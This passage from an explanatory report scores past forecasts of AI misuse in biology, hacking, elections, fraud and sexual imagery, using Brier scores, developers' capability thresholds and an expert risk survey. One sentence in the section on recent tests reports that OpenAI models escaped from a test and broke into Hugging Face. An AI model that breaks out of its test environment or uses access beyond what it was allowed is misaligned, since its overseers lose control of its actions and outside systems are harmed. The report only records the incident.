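| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but the true rate with AI was almost certainly far below 27%. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners, though Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small.

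Other evidence suggests that the gap is in the physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training who used AI performed at or above expert level, but they worked on a computer, not in a laboratory. AI can pass a written test about experiments before it can make a beginner good at doing them.

The two surveys also differ on how much the written test matters. The first group thought the annual risk would rise to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed their group after o3 had done so, and its median was still 0.3%. But these were different people answering a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, and some may not have known about o3. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate and nine raised it.

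### The marks so far

Two forecasts of hacking, Koch's and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, run to 2028. In the last of Koch's three periods, 18 to 36 months ahead, criminals sell ready-made services built on agents, and more attackers run campaigns with several stages. Parts of this seem to be arriving early, since attackers were already using free agent frameworks in 2026. NCSC has also warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

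The table scores the forecasts in date order. Some of the marks are debatable.

| Forecast | Due | Area | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Early 2023 | Mostly right, missed sexual imagery | No figures | Most came later |
| University College London workshop, 2019 | 2034 | Right on impersonation and phishing, missed sexual imagery | Ranking only | Not yet |
| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, 2020 | No date in summary | Right | No figures in summary | No date to mark |
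| Election warnings, 2023–24 | End of 2024 | Right | Far too high | Wrong for 2024 |
| NCSC, January 2024 | January 2026 | Right | Probably too low inside networks | Mostly right |
| NCSC, May 2025 | 2027 | Right so far | Not yet | Not yet |
| Forecasting Research Institute, virology test | After 2030 | Right | Not applicable | At least five years out |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemic risk | 2028 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
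| Parry and colleagues, laboratory trial | 2025 | Not applicable | About five times too high | Not applicable |
| Koch, 2026 | 2028 | Not yet | Not yet | Partly early |
| NCSC, 2026 | 2028 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

The column for area makes the forecasts look better than they were. A list of 19 kinds of attack will probably include several correct forecasts, and the scoring doesn't penalize misses such as robots and driverless cars. A police force that could afford to prepare for only three of the 19 would have found the list much less useful.

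### Why scoring is hard

Some forecasts describe an area of misuse too vaguely for anyone to check them. In 2017, 62% of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That forecast had a deadline, but Brundage and colleagues pointed out that it is often difficult to tell whether AI, simpler software or a person produced a phishing campaign.

Probabilities also get lost as writers repeat a forecast. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says Britain is "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, calls such attacks "likely" by 2028, while Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that they "could" happen. British intelligence analysts use a yardstick that defines "likely" as about 55–75% but gives no number for "could".

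A warning about misuse can also prompt precautions that prevent it. Before the 2024 elections, companies blocked requests for pictures of politicians, journalists looked for fakes, and voters heard that they might see some. Few fakes succeeded. This may be partly because the precautions worked, or because the threat had always been small. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted the small effect, which supports the second explanation, but nobody can test it by rerunning the elections without the warnings.

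Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by making separate forecasts for a world with precautions and one without, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Its median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

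The Brier score can grade a forecast that has a probability, a deadline and a clear test of whether the event happened. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

The NCSC's forecast that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" can be scored as 30%, the midpoint of the range of about 25–35% that the word covers on the analysts' yardstick. If no such attack happens by the deadline, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If one does, it is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a single surprise would make the agency look worse than that person. But if three in ten events that the agency calls unlikely happen, its average score on them will be 0.21, which is better than 0.25.

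Forecasting skill can be measured only over many questions. In *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that compares human and AI forecasters, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121, where lower is better. Forecasters of AI misuse have so far answered too few questions of this kind for a useful average.

### Experts against a plain baseline

A forecast is useful if it is more accurate than what people could have guessed without it. A reasonable guess is that people will misuse AI next year in the same ways as this year, but more cheaply and in greater numbers. Anyone who guessed this at the start of 2018 would have named sexual imagery, which both the Oxford and London groups left out. Anyone who guessed it at the start of 2024 would have expected ordinary edited videos and familiar political falsehoods, and would have been more accurate than the officials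 who expected a flood of convincing fakes.

The NCSC's forecasts have done fairly well, partly because they closely resemble this baseline. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Anthropic's data on banned accounts are consistent with this, since the most common techniques hardly changed over the year.

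Over the same year, however, a growing share of those accounts scored medium risk or higher. The baseline can't predict changes like that because "more cheaply" could mean 10% cheaper or 90% cheaper. Realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse already existed in 2024, but the baseline would not have predicted that the Internet Watch Foundation would find more than 250 times as many in 2025. It also would not have predicted that Grok would make sexual images of women by the million, even though such images were the oldest misuse of generative AI.

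RAINN did better in that case. It warned about sexual abuse with Grok's new video mode months before the wave of altered photographs, though that wave involved still pictures and a different feature. RAINN knew what the product could do and what people had done with similar tools. The general forecasts covered AI as a whole and could not have predicted which company would release an editing tool to millions of users.

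The baseline can never predict the first case of anything. In biology it predicts no engineered epidemic next year, and it will probably be right for a long time. Expert forecasts would score almost the same, since a forecaster who gives 0.3% every year gets a Brier score of 0.000009 in a year without an epidemic, compared with 0 for the baseline. At a true risk of 0.3% a year, an epidemic would occur about once every 330 years, and at 1.5%, about once every 67 years. That is too long to wait to find out which group of experts was right, so decisions about biology have to rest on arguments and indirect tests.

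### Capability thresholds

AI developers act on forecasts of this kind when they set capability thresholds, which are rules made in advance that require stronger safeguards if a model shows a certain ability in testing. Developers set these rules because they predict that the ability would otherwise lead to serious harm. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both worked on the 2018 forecast with Brundage, later helped found Anthropic, which published its first such policy in 2023. OpenAI published one the same year.

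Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested whether a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make a known biological or chemical weapon. They compare the model's answers with those of experts and watch novices work with and without it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model could give such help. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies used filters to block dangerous biological requests, and Anthropic also tightened security against theft of the model's files.

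Nobody had reported an attack by a novice using a chatbot, and the laboratory trial suggests that models of that period gave beginners little practical help. Judged by that evidence, the companies acted early. But acting late would have been far worse than acting early if the fear had been justified, and the virology result shows that a reassuring test can quickly go out of date. The trial also covered only novices, and Anthropic now says it cannot rule out that its current models help trained scientists.

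In hacking, harm came before many of the restrictions. Criminals and spies used Anthropic's Claude against real networks in the summer of 2025. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic had added filters to its most capable models that block requests such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Other requests are useful to both attackers and defenders, and the company sends the riskier ones through a programme for people who do defensive work. It also studied the hacking abilities of its strongest model before offering it more widely.

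More recent tests support the concern about hacking. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026), the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, in which the testers had planted no flaw. Seven months into 2026, OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, so the companies had some warning of their own.

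One criticism of these lists is that they leave out the misuse that has harmed the most people so far. The companies' thresholds for biology and hacking do not cover fraud or sexual imagery. OpenAI's first policy did track persuasion, which is closer to fraud, but the company dropped that category in 2025. A developer could reply that it already forbids fraud and sexual abuse and bans accounts for them. It could add that testing for new abilities would not catch this misuse, because older models are good enough for scammers.

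That reply is fair as far as testing goes, but thresholds give warning of a shift only when it begins with a new ability. The Grok wave began when a company put an existing ability into a popular app, and the dating-app studio needed only a model that could stay in character. Kamachee and colleagues argued that developers could foresee the abuse of video models from what had happened with image models, which requires studying past misuse rather than testing capabilities.

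### What experts expect now

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey of expert opinion, shows the same concentration on mass harm. The survey covered 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then change their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

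A catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing one by autumn 2030. With practical, affordable precautions, they put the chance at 12%. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 27% of them included weapons and cyberattacks and 22% included disinformation and influence. Fraud was not among the five most common choices, and sexual imagery did not have its own category.

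The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 90%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks probably overlap, and one event could count under several headings. They also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than others, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The laboratory trial showed the same pattern, and the virologists' forecasts were further from the result than the superforecasters' were.

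The forecast has a deadline and probabilities, which makes it easier to score than most earlier ones. People could still disagree about whether losses have met its financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, and at that rate the total would pass $100 billion within five years. Whoever scores the forecast in 2030 will have to decide how much of that money criminals could have stolen without AI.
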